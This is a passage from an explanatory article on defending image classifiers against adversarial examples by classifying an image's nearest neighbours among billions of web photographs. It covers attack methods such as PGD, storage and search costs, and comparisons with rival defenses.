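# Projecting images onto web-scale image collections as a defense against adversarial examples

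## What is an adversarial image, and what would it mean to project it onto real photographs?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make an image classifier mislabel it. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs the name of a class, such as "panda", and the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs of different things until AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled them all as ostriches. Despite more than a decade of work on defenses, the problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks remain far less robust than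 human vision.

*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* proposes a system that classifies real photographs in place of the suspect picture. The system finds the photographs most similar to the picture in a database of up to 50 billion web images. Most other defenses change how the network learns, or clean up the picture before the network classifies it. Abhimanyu Dubey, Laurens van der Maaten, Zeki Yalniz, Yixuan Li and Dhruv Mahajan did the work at Facebook AI, and Dubey also had a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They published the paper at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) in June 2019.

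### How an attacker makes one

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, a common input size for classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Call that list x and the correct class y. Engineers train a classifier h by means of a loss L(x, y; h), a number that is large when h gives the correct class a low probability. Training adjusts the network to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture to drive the loss up. Dubey and colleagues write the attacker's problem this way:

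x* = arg max L(x′, y; h), over all x′ with Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

In words: among all pictures x′ that differ from x by no more than the limit ε, find the one with the highest loss. The symbol Δ stands for the perturbation size,

Δ(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

where the double bars mean ordinary Euclidean length (square every value, add the squares, take the root). So the perturbation size is the length of the change as a fraction of the length of the original picture. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, had used the same measure, and the 2019 experiments run on their attack code.

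Nobody can solve this maximization exactly for a deep network, so attackers increase the loss step by step. To choose each step, they use the gradient, a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each value in the picture. A positive slope means that raising the value raises the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a single step, moving every value by the same tiny amount, up if its slope was positive and down if it was negative. This made the classifier GoogLeNet label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

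Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test, and nearly all the experiments on the nearest-neighbour defence use it as the attack.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
2. Add a small amount α to every value with a positive slope, and subtract α from every value with a negative one.
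3. If the total change now exceeds the limit, pull the picture back to the nearest one within it, and clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

The steps can be written as x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)), where Π is the pulling back in the third step. Π is the "projection" in the attack's name and is unrelated to the defense's projection onto photographs. The attack is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as descending on its negative. An attacker can run the procedure from several random starting points near the original and keep the best result.

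To test how well PGD finds the worst picture, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated, far worse pictures might exist. A classifier's accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on its true robustness, since a stronger attack can only lower it. Dubey and colleagues used ten rounds of PGD, a modest test, following the paper that introduced adversarial logit pairing, a training method meant to make networks resistant. That method later failed against PGD with more rounds, according to the survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

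### What a perturbation size of 0.06 allows

The main 2019 results use a limit of 0.06. Suppose the root-mean-square of a picture's 150,528 values is 0.5, which is plausible. The picture's length is then 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. The limit allows a change whose length is at most 6 per cent of that, or about 11.6. If the change is spread evenly, each value changes by 0.03, or 7.65 on the scale from 0 to 255 that image files use. A darker picture has a smaller length, so the limit allows a smaller change.

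An adversarial image published by Guo and colleagues allows a rough check of the root-mean-square value assumed above. They made the image with steps of 0.03, and its perturbation size was 0.075. If every value had moved by exactly 0.03, the original would have had a root-mean-square value of 0.4, close to the assumed 0.5. The check is only rough because their attack takes repeated steps, so the total change in a value may not be 0.03.

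A distortion of 0.06 is large compared with those in the early work. A shift of about one unit on the 255 scale was enough for the panda. The ostrich images had an average distortion of 0.0065 per value, between a fourth and a fifth of the 0.03 in the illustration. Dubey and colleagues describe 0.04 as a small perturbation and 0.08 as a large one, so the 0.06 in their usual test is in the middle.

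A change of 3% per value can overturn a classification if the changes are in the right direction. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits, with a standard deviation as large as the whole range of pixel values, and a network still classified 51% of the barely readable results correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every product shifts the same way and the sum grows by ε·m·n. For ε = 0.03 and n = 150,528, that is about 4,500 times m. If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel, and with weights of equal size the sum would typically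 move by only ε·m·√n, about 12 times m.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. The success of their one-step attack is evidence for that view. Salvatore and colleagues object that the linear account does not easily explain why repeated steps work better than a single one. Researchers have not agreed on the cause. The useful point for what follows is that a change can be small in every value and still have a large effect on the output.

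### Features, neighbours and class probabilities

The photographs in these experiments come mostly from ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. Some classes are very similar, such as golden retrievers and Labradors, so a misclassification can be minor or serious. The classifier under attack is ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers.

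Each layer of such a network turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces a score for every class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers form the softmax vector, the classifier's list of class probabilities for that image. For ImageNet the vector has 1,000 entries, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest entry.

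The lists of numbers the network computes before the final scores are also useful, because two photographs of retrievers in different poses may differ at almost every pixel yet produce similar numbers in a late layer. Engineers call these numbers features, and the part of the network that computes them the feature extractor. Szegedy and colleagues gave some evidence that features reflect what is in a picture. They chose random directions in feature space, collected the images lying furthest along each, and found that the images in each group had something visibly in common.

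A test image's K nearest neighbours are the K photographs in the database whose features are closest to its own in Euclidean distance. The defense uses this distance as a proxy for similarity of content. Five years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that if a change too small to see can move an image into a different class inside the network, then distance between features does not reliably match visual similarity. A perturbation that moves the features far enough will also change which photographs the search returns.

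### The image manifold and the plan that follows from it

An image made of 150,528 random values looks like static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the manifold hypothesis is a claim about the shape of that part. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as the idea that data that seem to need many dimensions lie on a surface, or manifold, that needs far fewer. In its example of face pictures, moving along the surface changes the expression or pose and always produces another face, while a random point off the surface usually shows nothing recognizable.

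Some measurements are consistent with this idea. Salvatore and colleagues took photographs from single ImageNet classes and computed the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the photographs along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation runs along one direction, and 150,528 if it spreads equally over all 150,528 directions. They found a ratio of about 20. This shows only that most of the variation is concentrated in a few directions, which is a weaker claim than that photographs lie on a thin surface.

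Dubey and colleagues' second hypothesis is that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the manifold of natural images, meaning that no physical process, such as photographing a scene, could have produced the result. This is an assumption of the defense rather than a finding, and it does not hold for all adversarial images, since other researchers have found some on the manifold.

If the assumption holds, though, projection may be a remedy. In geometry, projecting a point onto a surface means replacing it with the nearest point on that surface. If an attacker has pushed a photograph a short way off the manifold, projecting it back should return it to near where it started, and a classifier should then handle it normally.

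Nobody has an equation for the manifold of photographs, so earlier defenses used a generative model in its place, a network trained to produce or score realistic images. Defense-GAN searches its generator's possible outputs for the image closest to the suspect one. PixelDefend changes each pixel, within a set bound, to the value its model rates most probable. Wiyatno and colleagues report that a later attack defeated both. Dubey and colleagues instead treat a very large collection of real photographs as a sample of the manifold. They find the stored images nearest to the suspect one, classify those and combine the predictions.

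"Projection" is used loosely here. A true projection of a doctored photograph of a dog would be a clean photograph of the same dog. The defense instead finds the photographs nearest to it in features rather than pixels, and these probably show other dogs. It doesn't recover a clean version of the original, but it only needs enough of these neighbours to belong to the right class.

### What the attacker knows

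An attack on this system could use the classifier, the feature extractor and the database, and results vary greatly with which of these the attacker can access. Dubey and colleagues sort attacks into three settings, which they first define abstractly. A gray-box attacker, for instance, has "partial information" about what went into the classifier. Their experiments give more specific and useful definitions.

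In the main gray-box experiments, the attacker runs PGD on the same ResNet-50 that the defense uses for classification, but does not know that the defense runs a neighbour search first. Guo and colleagues had used "gray-box" in the same way. In the black-box experiments, the attacker does not know about the search and has no access to the ResNet-50 either, so the attack runs on ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family, and the defense receives the resulting images.

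Such a transferred attack can work because networks share many weaknesses, but how well it works depends on the pair of networks. When Szegedy and colleagues moved adversarial digits between six simple models, the receiving model misclassified from 2% to 87% of them. Elsewhere, "black-box" often describes an attacker who can submit pictures to the target and observe its outputs, as Wiyatno and colleagues define it. The 2019 black-box attacker makes no such queries, so those results don't measure how well the defense would work against an attacker who does.

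A white-box attacker knows everything: the classifier, the feature extractor, the fact that the system searches for neighbours, and the database it searches.

The 2019 paper by Dubey and colleagues uses "gray-box" for two different attackers, which can mislead. In the main results, the gray-box attacker doesn't know that the neighbour search exists. In later experiments, the attacker knows about the search, designs the attack against it, and holds part of the defender's database. "Defense-aware attack with partial database access" is a clumsier name for the second case but less likely to confuse. Gray-box accuracy in the main experiments doesn't show how well the defense holds up against this better-informed attacker.

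## How does the defense classify an image, step by step?

Before any suspect image arrives, Dubey and colleagues run each photograph in the database through ResNet-50 and store its softmax vector and a short list of features to search by. Classifying a new image then mostly involves looking up this stored data.

Suppose the new picture is a photograph of a golden retriever, and an attacker has altered it so that ResNet-50 would call it something else. The system handles it like this:

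1. Run the picture through ResNet-50 as far as a layer called conv_5_1, near the end of the network, and copy that layer's 100,352 output values.
2. Average these values over the area of the picture, which leaves 2,048.
3. Reduce the 2,048 values to 256 by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard compression method.
4. Search the database for the K = 50 photographs whose 256 values lie closest.
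5. Fetch the stored softmax vectors of those 50 photographs.
6. Take a weighted average of the 50 vectors and output the class with the largest entry.

Suppose the defense averages the predictions for just two neighbours, with equal weight. ResNet-50 gives the first a probability of 0.7 for golden retriever and 0.3 for Labrador, and the second 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so the defense classifies the image as a golden retriever. The version that worked best gave more weight to neighbours that ResNet-50 had classified with more confidence.

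The system never computes class probabilities for the suspect picture itself, and the weights depend only on the neighbours' own predictions. The attacker's changes can therefore affect the answer only by altering which 50 photographs the search returns.

### Compressing the features

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 holds its intermediate results as a stack of grids. Each grid records how strongly one visual pattern shows up at each position in the picture. At conv_5_1 there are 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 positions. Spatial average pooling, the second step above, replaces each grid with its mean, so the result reflects how much of a pattern the picture contains but not where. Dubey and colleagues found that pooling raised accuracy as well as making the PCA cheaper. They also tried three earlier layers, where they pooled less and kept a coarse grid:

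| Layer | Values before pooling | Values after pooling | Values after PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv_2_3 | 256 × 56 × 56 = 802,816 | 256 × 7 × 7 = 12,544 | 256 |
| conv_3_4 | 512 × 28 × 28 = 401,408 | 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 | 256 |
| conv_4_6 | 1,024 × 14 × 14 = 200,704 | 1,024 × 4 × 4 = 16,384 | 256 |
| conv_5_1 | 2,048 × 7 × 7 = 100,352 | 2,048 | 256 |

PCA finds the directions in feature space along which a large sample of pictures differs most. Keeping only the first 256 directions amounts to computing z = W(a − m), where a is the list of 2,048 pooled values, m is the average of such lists over the sample, and W is a 256 × 2,048 table of fixed numbers. Dubey and colleagues computed m and W from 3 million randomly chosen photographs for the web databases, and from the whole training set for ImageNet.

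The defender uses a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet in the usual way and fits only the PCA and the search index, neither of which needs labels. Adding a photograph to the collection later takes one run through the network. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *The Faiss library* that a nearest-neighbour classifier takes less work to update with new examples than a neural network.

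Replacing the classifier, though, means recomputing every stored softmax vector, because they all come from the old one. At an assumed 1,000 photographs a second, one graphics processor (GPU) would take 19 months to process 50 billion photographs. A company would split the work across many GPUs, but changing the model would still be expensive.

### What the databases contain

The largest collections come from a social media website that Dubey and colleagues don't name. They label these collections "IG" and follow the collection method in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018), a study of public Instagram photographs by an overlapping team. IG-N-All is a random selection of N photographs, where N is up to 50 billion. IG-N-Targeted contains only photographs with at least one of 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet classes, and the largest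 such collection in the experiments has 1 billion photographs.

Mahajan and colleagues matched hashtags to ImageNet classes using WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms and supplies the class names. They looked up each hashtag as written and again with a space inserted at every possible position, so that #brownbear would find "brown bear". There are more hashtags than classes because one class can have several hashtags; #ursusarctos, for example, names the same animal. In the defense, the hashtags only determine which photographs get into the database. The class probabilities come from ResNet-50, so a misleading hashtag does not put a wrong label into the average.

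Mahajan and colleagues could find at most 940 million photographs with hashtags from the list of 1,500. That may be why the 50-billion collection exists only in the random version.

The other two databases are much smaller, and both are public. YFCC-100M holds 100 million photographs from Flickr, and IN-1.3M is the ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million images. Outsiders cannot obtain the social media collections. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers could not know exactly which photographs the team had used or download them in bulk. Anyone who wants to repeat the billion-image experiments must first build a different database.

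A collection this large may already contain some of the test images, in which case the search could return the unaltered original. Mahajan and colleagues checked their 3.5 billion photographs for such copies and, after inspecting candidates by eye, found 150 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, or 0.3%. Dubey and colleagues report no such check. At that rate, copies could hardly change the accuracy figures, though a database of 50 billion images probably contains more of them.

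### How much storage it takes

At four bytes per number, 256 features take up 1,024 bytes and a softmax vector takes up 4,000. The rest is multiplication:

| Stored for each photograph | Bytes | 1 billion photographs | 50 billion photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 pooled values | 8,192 | 8.2 TB | 410 TB |
| 256 features after PCA | 1,024 | 1.0 TB | 51 TB |
| 32-byte compressed code | 32 | 0.03 TB | 1.6 TB |
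| Softmax vector, 1,000 classes | 4,000 | 4.0 TB | 200 TB |

The softmax vectors take up a lot of space, but they can stay on disk because the system reads only 50 of them, about 200 kilobytes, for each image it classifies. Dubey and colleagues kept them in a key-value store, a simple database that returns the record stored under a given identifier. They don't say whether they kept all 1,000 entries of each vector. A defender short of space could keep only the 20 largest probabilities in each vector, with a two-byte class number beside each. That would take 120 bytes per photograph, or 6 TB for 50 billion, but would make the average slightly inexact.

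The features are harder to store, because each search must read many of them quickly. Dubey and colleagues ran the search on GPUs. If each GPU has 32 GB of memory, 51 TB of features would fill about 1,600 of them.

For the 50-billion database they therefore used a more compact representation, which they describe in a single sentence as R-MAC pooling, bit quantization and dimensionality reduction. R-MAC, short for "regional maximum activations of convolutions", takes the maximum of each grid within several fixed regions of the picture, whereas average pooling takes one mean over the whole picture. Mahajan and colleagues had used it because it makes the features less sensitive to cropping. The resulting list still has 2,048 values, so the reduction in size comes from the quantization and dimensionality reduction.

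Dubey and colleagues don't give the code length for their 50-billion-image index, so the best guide to what they did is the method they cite, from Mahajan and colleagues. That method reduces the 2,048 values to 512 by PCA and then to 256. It then applies product quantization, which splits the 256 values into 32 pieces of eight. For each piece, a clustering algorithm finds 256 typical examples in advance, and the index stores only the number of the closest one, which fits in one byte. Each photograph's 256 values then take up 32 bytes instead of 1,024.

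"Bit quantization" could also mean the cruder method that Douze and colleagues describe, which compares each value with a threshold and stores a single bit for above or below. For 256 values that is 256 bits, again 32 bytes. If the features had 256 dimensions, 50 billion of them needed about 1.6 TB on either reading, which is 50 GPUs' worth of memory before counting identifiers. Comparing the 50-billion database with the 1-billion one doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the pooling, the compression and the choice of photographs also differ.

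### Searching without comparing everything

Comparing one picture with 50 billion photographs would take 12.8 trillion multiplications, at 256 per photograph. Dubey and colleagues avoided this by using a software library called FAISS (Facebook AI Similarity Search). Its usual method for very large collections is the inverted file. A clustering algorithm divides feature space into regions, each with a centre, and the index lists the photographs in each region. The software finds the centres nearest to a new picture and compares the picture only with the photographs in those regions.

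With N photographs in C lists of equal length, a search that visits P lists makes

C + P × N / C

comparisons: one for each centre, then one for each photograph on the chosen lists. The total is smallest when C = √(P × N). For 50 billion photographs and 20 lists per search, that gives 1 million lists of 50,000 photographs each. A search then makes 1 million comparisons with centres and 1 million with photographs, or one for every 25,000 photographs in the database. Douze and colleagues, who give the formula, call it a rough approximation. Real lists are uneven, and an index with more lists has to visit more of them to stay equally accurate.

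Mahajan and colleagues used far more lists without a matching increase in comparisons with centres. They split the 256 values into two halves and clustered each half separately into 2¹⁴ = 16,384 groups. Every pair of groups defines a list, so there are about 268 million possible lists but only 32,768 centres to check. Their 3.5 billion photographs averaged 13 per list. A search visited 256 lists, or about 3,300 photographs if all the lists were equally full.

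The comparisons also take little computation. The software leaves the incoming picture's features uncompressed and splits them into the same 32 pieces as the stored codes. It calculates the distance from each piece to each of that piece's 256 typical examples once and stores the results in a table. It can then approximate the distance to any stored photograph by adding 32 table entries.

These shortcuts sometimes miss a true neighbour. The usual measure of quality is recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds. When Facebook released FAISS in 2017, its engineers searched 1 billion image vectors in under 30 gigabytes of memory. A query took less than 2 milliseconds on one processor thread, and the search ranked the true nearest neighbour first in 40% of queries.

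Newer hardware and software are much faster, at least on smaller collections. Meta's *Accelerating GPU indexes in Faiss with NVIDIA cuVS* (2025) reports 0.17 milliseconds per query on an H100 GPU for 100 million vectors of 96 numbers, at 95% recall of the ten nearest vectors. Building that index took 73 seconds.

Compression has improved too. Product quantization often needs a second pass that rechecks a shortlist against the uncompressed vectors, which take up extra memory. *GPU-Native Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with IVF-RaBitQ* (2026) describes an index that doesn't need the uncompressed vectors. The index held 150 million vectors in about 18 gigabytes. At 90% recall, it answered 1.58 times as many queries per second as product quantization with the recheck. Product quantization without the recheck never reached 90% recall.

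Web-scale indexes are no longer exceptional. Douze and colleagues describe one that holds 1.5 trillion vectors, 30 times as many as the largest database in the 2019 experiments. It stores 54 bytes per vector and answers a query in roughly one second using 20 servers. For collections of up to a billion vectors, they found that search time grew as the 0.34th power of the number of vectors, at 90% recall of the single nearest neighbour. If that held beyond a billion, searching 50 billion photographs would take about 3.8 times as long as searching 1 billion.

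Dubey and colleagues say that a search over billions of images takes milliseconds, but they report no recall for their own indexes. Moderate recall is probably enough for the defense, since the answer stays the same if the search misses one golden retriever and returns another. However, published recall figures describe ordinary queries. Douze and colleagues draw their test queries from the same distribution as the database and do not consider queries from other distributions. If adversarial images lie off the manifold, as the defense assumes, they come from a different distribution, and recall for them could be lower.

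### Averaging features instead of predictions

At the same 2019 conference, Zhao and Cho presented another design in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples*. They also retrieve the stored pictures most similar to the suspect one, but they average the neighbours' features and classify the result once, whereas Dubey and colleagues classify every neighbour and average the answers.

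Their network has a feature extractor φ and a final classifier g, which turns features into class probabilities. Normally g would receive φ(x), the features of the suspect picture x. Zhao and Cho give it a blend of the features of K neighbours x′₁, …, x′_K, where K is 5 or 10:

P(x) = α₁φ(x′₁) + … + α_Kφ(x′_K)

The weights α are non-negative and sum to one. All the blends such weights can produce form the neighbours' convex hull. For two neighbours, the hull is the line segment between them in feature space, and for three it is a triangle. Zhao and Cho treat the hull as a local approximation of the image manifold, reasoning that a point between two pictures in feature space often corresponds to a plausible picture. g therefore receives a point in the hull, no matter how far the attacker has moved φ(x).

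A true projection would choose the weights that minimize ‖φ(x) − P(x)‖², the squared distance between φ(x) and the blend. Zhao and Cho reject this as computationally infeasible because the features have hundreds of dimensions or more. That reason looks weak for ten neighbours, since the problem has only ten unknowns and depends on the features only through 65 inner products, 55 among the neighbours and 10 between the neighbours and the suspect picture. A better argument for their alternative is that it can be trained to give the right class, which the nearest point in the hull may not do.

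The alternative is an attention mechanism, a learned rule for deciding how much each item in a set should count. It scores each neighbour by

β_k = φ(x′_k)ᵀ U φ(x)

where U is a table of numbers set during training, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, α_k = exp(β_k) / Σ exp(β_j). A neighbour counts for more if its features match those of the suspect picture in the ways that U has come to emphasize. The suspect picture therefore influences the result twice, through the choice of neighbours and again through their weights. In the design of Dubey and colleagues it has only the first kind of influence.

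Zhao and Cho also wanted to handle adversarial images that lie on the manifold, which projection cannot remove. They attribute these partly to gaps between training examples, where a classifier can behave erratically. Because g is trained on only a few points in any one hull, it could also behave erratically inside the hull. Their remedy, local mixup, blends the neighbours' features using random weights and trains g to output the same blend of the neighbours' labels. If seven of ten neighbours are golden retrievers, three are Labradors and the weights are equal, the target is 0.7 golden retriever and 0.3 Labrador. The original mixup method blends two random training examples, but local mixup blends only neighbours because g only has to classify points inside such hulls.

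The system can also add randomness by retrieving many more neighbours than it needs and building the hull from K of them chosen at random. Picking 10 out of 100, for example, allows about 17 trillion different hulls, and the attacker cannot tell in advance which one the system will use. Retrieving the extra neighbours makes the search take longer.

This design takes more training than the one by Dubey and colleagues. It first needs a conventional network to supply the fixed features for the search. For CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), Zhao and Cho then trained φ, g and the attention weights from scratch. For ImageNet, they saved time by keeping the features of a pretrained ResNet-18 and training only the parts after them.

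Local mixup also needs a label for every neighbour retrieved during training. Zhao and Cho retrieved neighbours from the training set for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and from 531,000 additional labelled pictures for SVHN. Dubey and colleagues can use billions of random web photographs only because their method doesn't need labels for them.

Zhao and Cho had at most 1.3 million pictures to search, so they could use locality-sensitive hashing, an older method that sorts feature lists into buckets according to where they fall along random directions. In the 2018 preprint of the same work, *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, they named FAISS as an option for much larger collections.

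### An early relative

Orhan, in *A Simple Cache Model for Image Recognition* (2018), used stored examples mainly to make a network more accurate on ordinary pictures, and found that they also made it more robust. The idea came from language modelling, where a cache of recent text helps a model predict rare words. Orhan's cache stores the late-layer features of each training picture with its correct label. When the model classifies a new picture, each stored picture counts toward its label with a weight proportional to exp(θ s), where s is the inner product of the two pictures' features and θ sets how sharply the weights favour close matches. This is Zhao and Cho's formula for attention weights, with the single number θ in place of the trained table U.

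The model then mixes the outcome of the vote with the network's ordinary prediction:

p = (1 − λ) p_network + λ p_cache

The defense needs no training, and Orhan chose θ and λ by trying values on held-out pictures. With λ below 1, the suspect picture's classification still counts, so an attacker can target it directly. With λ = 1, the prediction depends only on stored pictures, as it does for Dubey and colleagues. That version was less accurate than the plain network on clean pictures, but more robust than the mixed version to adversarial images made for the plain network.

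Orhan's cache was limited to 275,000 pictures, 275 for each class, because using the whole ImageNet training set would have required too much computation. Orhan proposed compressing the features and using fast neighbour search to make larger caches possible.

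## How much accuracy does it recover when the attacker does not know about it?

Dubey and colleagues ran their main experiment on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the classifier. They altered test images with ten steps of PGD at a perturbation size of 0.06, then classified each one from its 50 nearest neighbours. Their best results came from a database of one billion photographs selected by hashtag, with more weight for neighbours that ResNet-50 had classified confidently:

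| | Clean | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defense | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 with neighbour search | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |

The gray-box attack lowers the undefended network's accuracy by 72.3 points, and the neighbour search restores 42.4 of them, or 59%. In the black-box setting, it restores 54.1 of the 71.5 points lost, or 76%.

The two attacks lower the undefended network's accuracy by almost the same amount, but defended accuracy differs by 12.5 points, probably because the search features also come from a ResNet-50. A perturbation computed on ResNet-50 changes those features more than one computed on ResNet-18.

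The defense lowers clean accuracy by 8 points, which is about 4,000 extra mistakes on the 50,000 ImageNet test images. Whether it is worth using depends partly on how common attacks are. If a share p of the incoming pictures is adversarial, gray-box accuracy is 76.1 − 72.3p without the defense and 68.1 − 21.9p with it. The two are equal when p = 8.0/50.4, or about 0.16, so a system makes fewer mistakes without the defense if fewer than about one in six of the pictures it receives are adversarial. For black-box attacks, the break-even point is about one in eight. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but a defender may care far more about those an attacker caused.

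Dubey and colleagues also tried FGSM, the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimizes the squared length of the change plus a penalty that applies while the original class still scores highest. They report similar trends for both when they vary the number of neighbours, the database size and the feature layer. They show these results only as graphs, so the exact accuracy figures are all for PGD.

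### Comparison with other defenses of the time

The 2019 paper compares these results with those of other defenses. The first three in the table come from Guo and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Defense | What it does | Clean | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop ensemble | Averages the predictions for 30 random crops of the picture | 65.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Total-variation minimization | Keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds a smooth picture from them | 63.5 | 33.8 | 59.7 |
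| Image quilting | Rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs | 41.4 | 37.9 | 61.8 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Trains the network to score a picture and its adversarial copy alike | 55.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| Retrieval-augmented network, on ResNet-18 | Classifies a blend of the neighbours' features | 60.9 | 25.9 | – |
| Neighbour search, 1 billion photographs | Averages the predictions for 50 neighbours | 68.1 | 46.2 | 58.7 |

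In the gray-box setting, the neighbour search beats the crop ensemble by 0.6 points, or 300 pictures if the test covered all 50,000. The paper gives no error bars. A crop ensemble needs no database, only 30 runs of the classifier on pieces of the picture, so the gray-box result alone would hardly justify storing a billion photographs. The neighbour search has a clearer lead over the crop ensemble on clean pictures (2.9 points) and in the black-box setting (7.5 points). But image quilting does better than the neighbour search against black-box attacks, and total-variation minimization does better by one point.

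Some of the entries are hard to compare. Quilting scores 61.8% under attack but only 41.4% on clean pictures. An attack should not make a classifier more accurate, so the two figures probably come from different networks. Guo and colleagues found that quilting greatly lowers the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean pictures, because the network was not trained on quilted ones. After they retrained it on quilted pictures, it scored 70.1% on clean pictures and 65.6% against a ten-step attack of size 0.06 computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. Both figures are higher than those for the neighbour search, though the neighbour search needs no retraining. When Guo and colleagues computed the attack on the retrained network, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

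The entry for adversarial logit pairing may not be comparable either. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), which introduced the method, reports the same 27.9%, but for white-box attacks on a different network, Inception-v3. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) later reduced that figure to 0.6%. The 2019 table also lists ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks against several others, at 5.1% in the black-box column. Guo and colleagues had measured 5.07% for that method by attacking the trained network directly, which is not a black-box test. These matches don't prove that the numbers were copied, but they are a reason not to read much into those two rows.

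Dubey and colleagues' defense beats Zhao and Cho's retrieval-augmented network by 20 points, but Zhao and Cho used a smaller network and searched only the ImageNet training set. When Dubey and colleagues' defense searches that same database, it scores 28.6% in the gray-box setting, and most of the lead disappears.

### Are the remaining mistakes serious?

The attacks in these experiments are untargeted, so any wrong class counts as a success. Dubey and colleagues observe that many of the mistakes are "fine-grained", such as Labrador for golden retriever. They argue that accuracy figures like theirs overstate what an attacker gains, because someone who wants an objectionable picture to pass as benign fails if the classifier mistakes it for a slightly different kind of objectionable picture. They base this on looking at examples and do not count how many mistakes are fine-grained.

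In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) counted which wrong labels ordinary networks, without this defense, gave to adversarial images. They collected 289,244 adversarial images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was among the five classes ranked highest for the unaltered picture. Of the pictures of dogs and other canines, 84.6% kept a canine label.

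Members of smaller groups stayed in their group less often, with 51.3% of felines staying felines and 44.3% of hoofed mammals staying hoofed mammals. Much of this is due to group size. ImageNet has 130 canine classes and 13 feline ones, so a wrong label picked at random would be canine for 13% of the canines and feline for only 1.2% of the felines. Relative to chance, errors on felines stayed within the group more often than errors on canines. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that man-made objects stayed in their groups less often than living things, which matters for a filter meant to detect weapons, for example.

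The argument holds for an attacker who accepts whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, but an attacker can also aim for a class with a very different meaning. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 11 groups and requires its attack to choose a label from a different group. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) introduces attacks that seek a wrong label far in meaning from the correct one. If a classifier mistook a golden retriever for a Labrador, the first paper's attack would have failed and the second paper's attacks would have achieved a poor result.

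A targeted attack tries to make the model predict one chosen class, rather than any wrong class. Dubey and colleagues concede that a randomly chosen target would be a more realistic test, since it would usually be unrelated to the original image, but they report no results for one. Kannan and colleagues had reported only targeted results on ImageNet, because an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model confuse two similar dog breeds, which has little bearing on security.

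The fine-grained argument doesn't apply to targeted attacks, which succeed only when the model outputs the exact class the attacker wanted. The defender is protected because targeted attacks transfer badly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a benchmark of more than a hundred transferred attacks. It included DiffPure, a defense that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean up the suspect picture. Nearly all the targeted attacks succeeded against DiffPure less than 3% of the time. The exception was a recent attack called OPS, which succeeded 39.1% of the time.

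An attacker who would accept any benign class has an easier task than one who needs a specific class, but a harder task than one who would accept any mistake. For the first attacker, the 2019 accuracy figures probably overstate the danger from the attacks tested, though by an unknown amount.

### How much stronger transferred attacks have become

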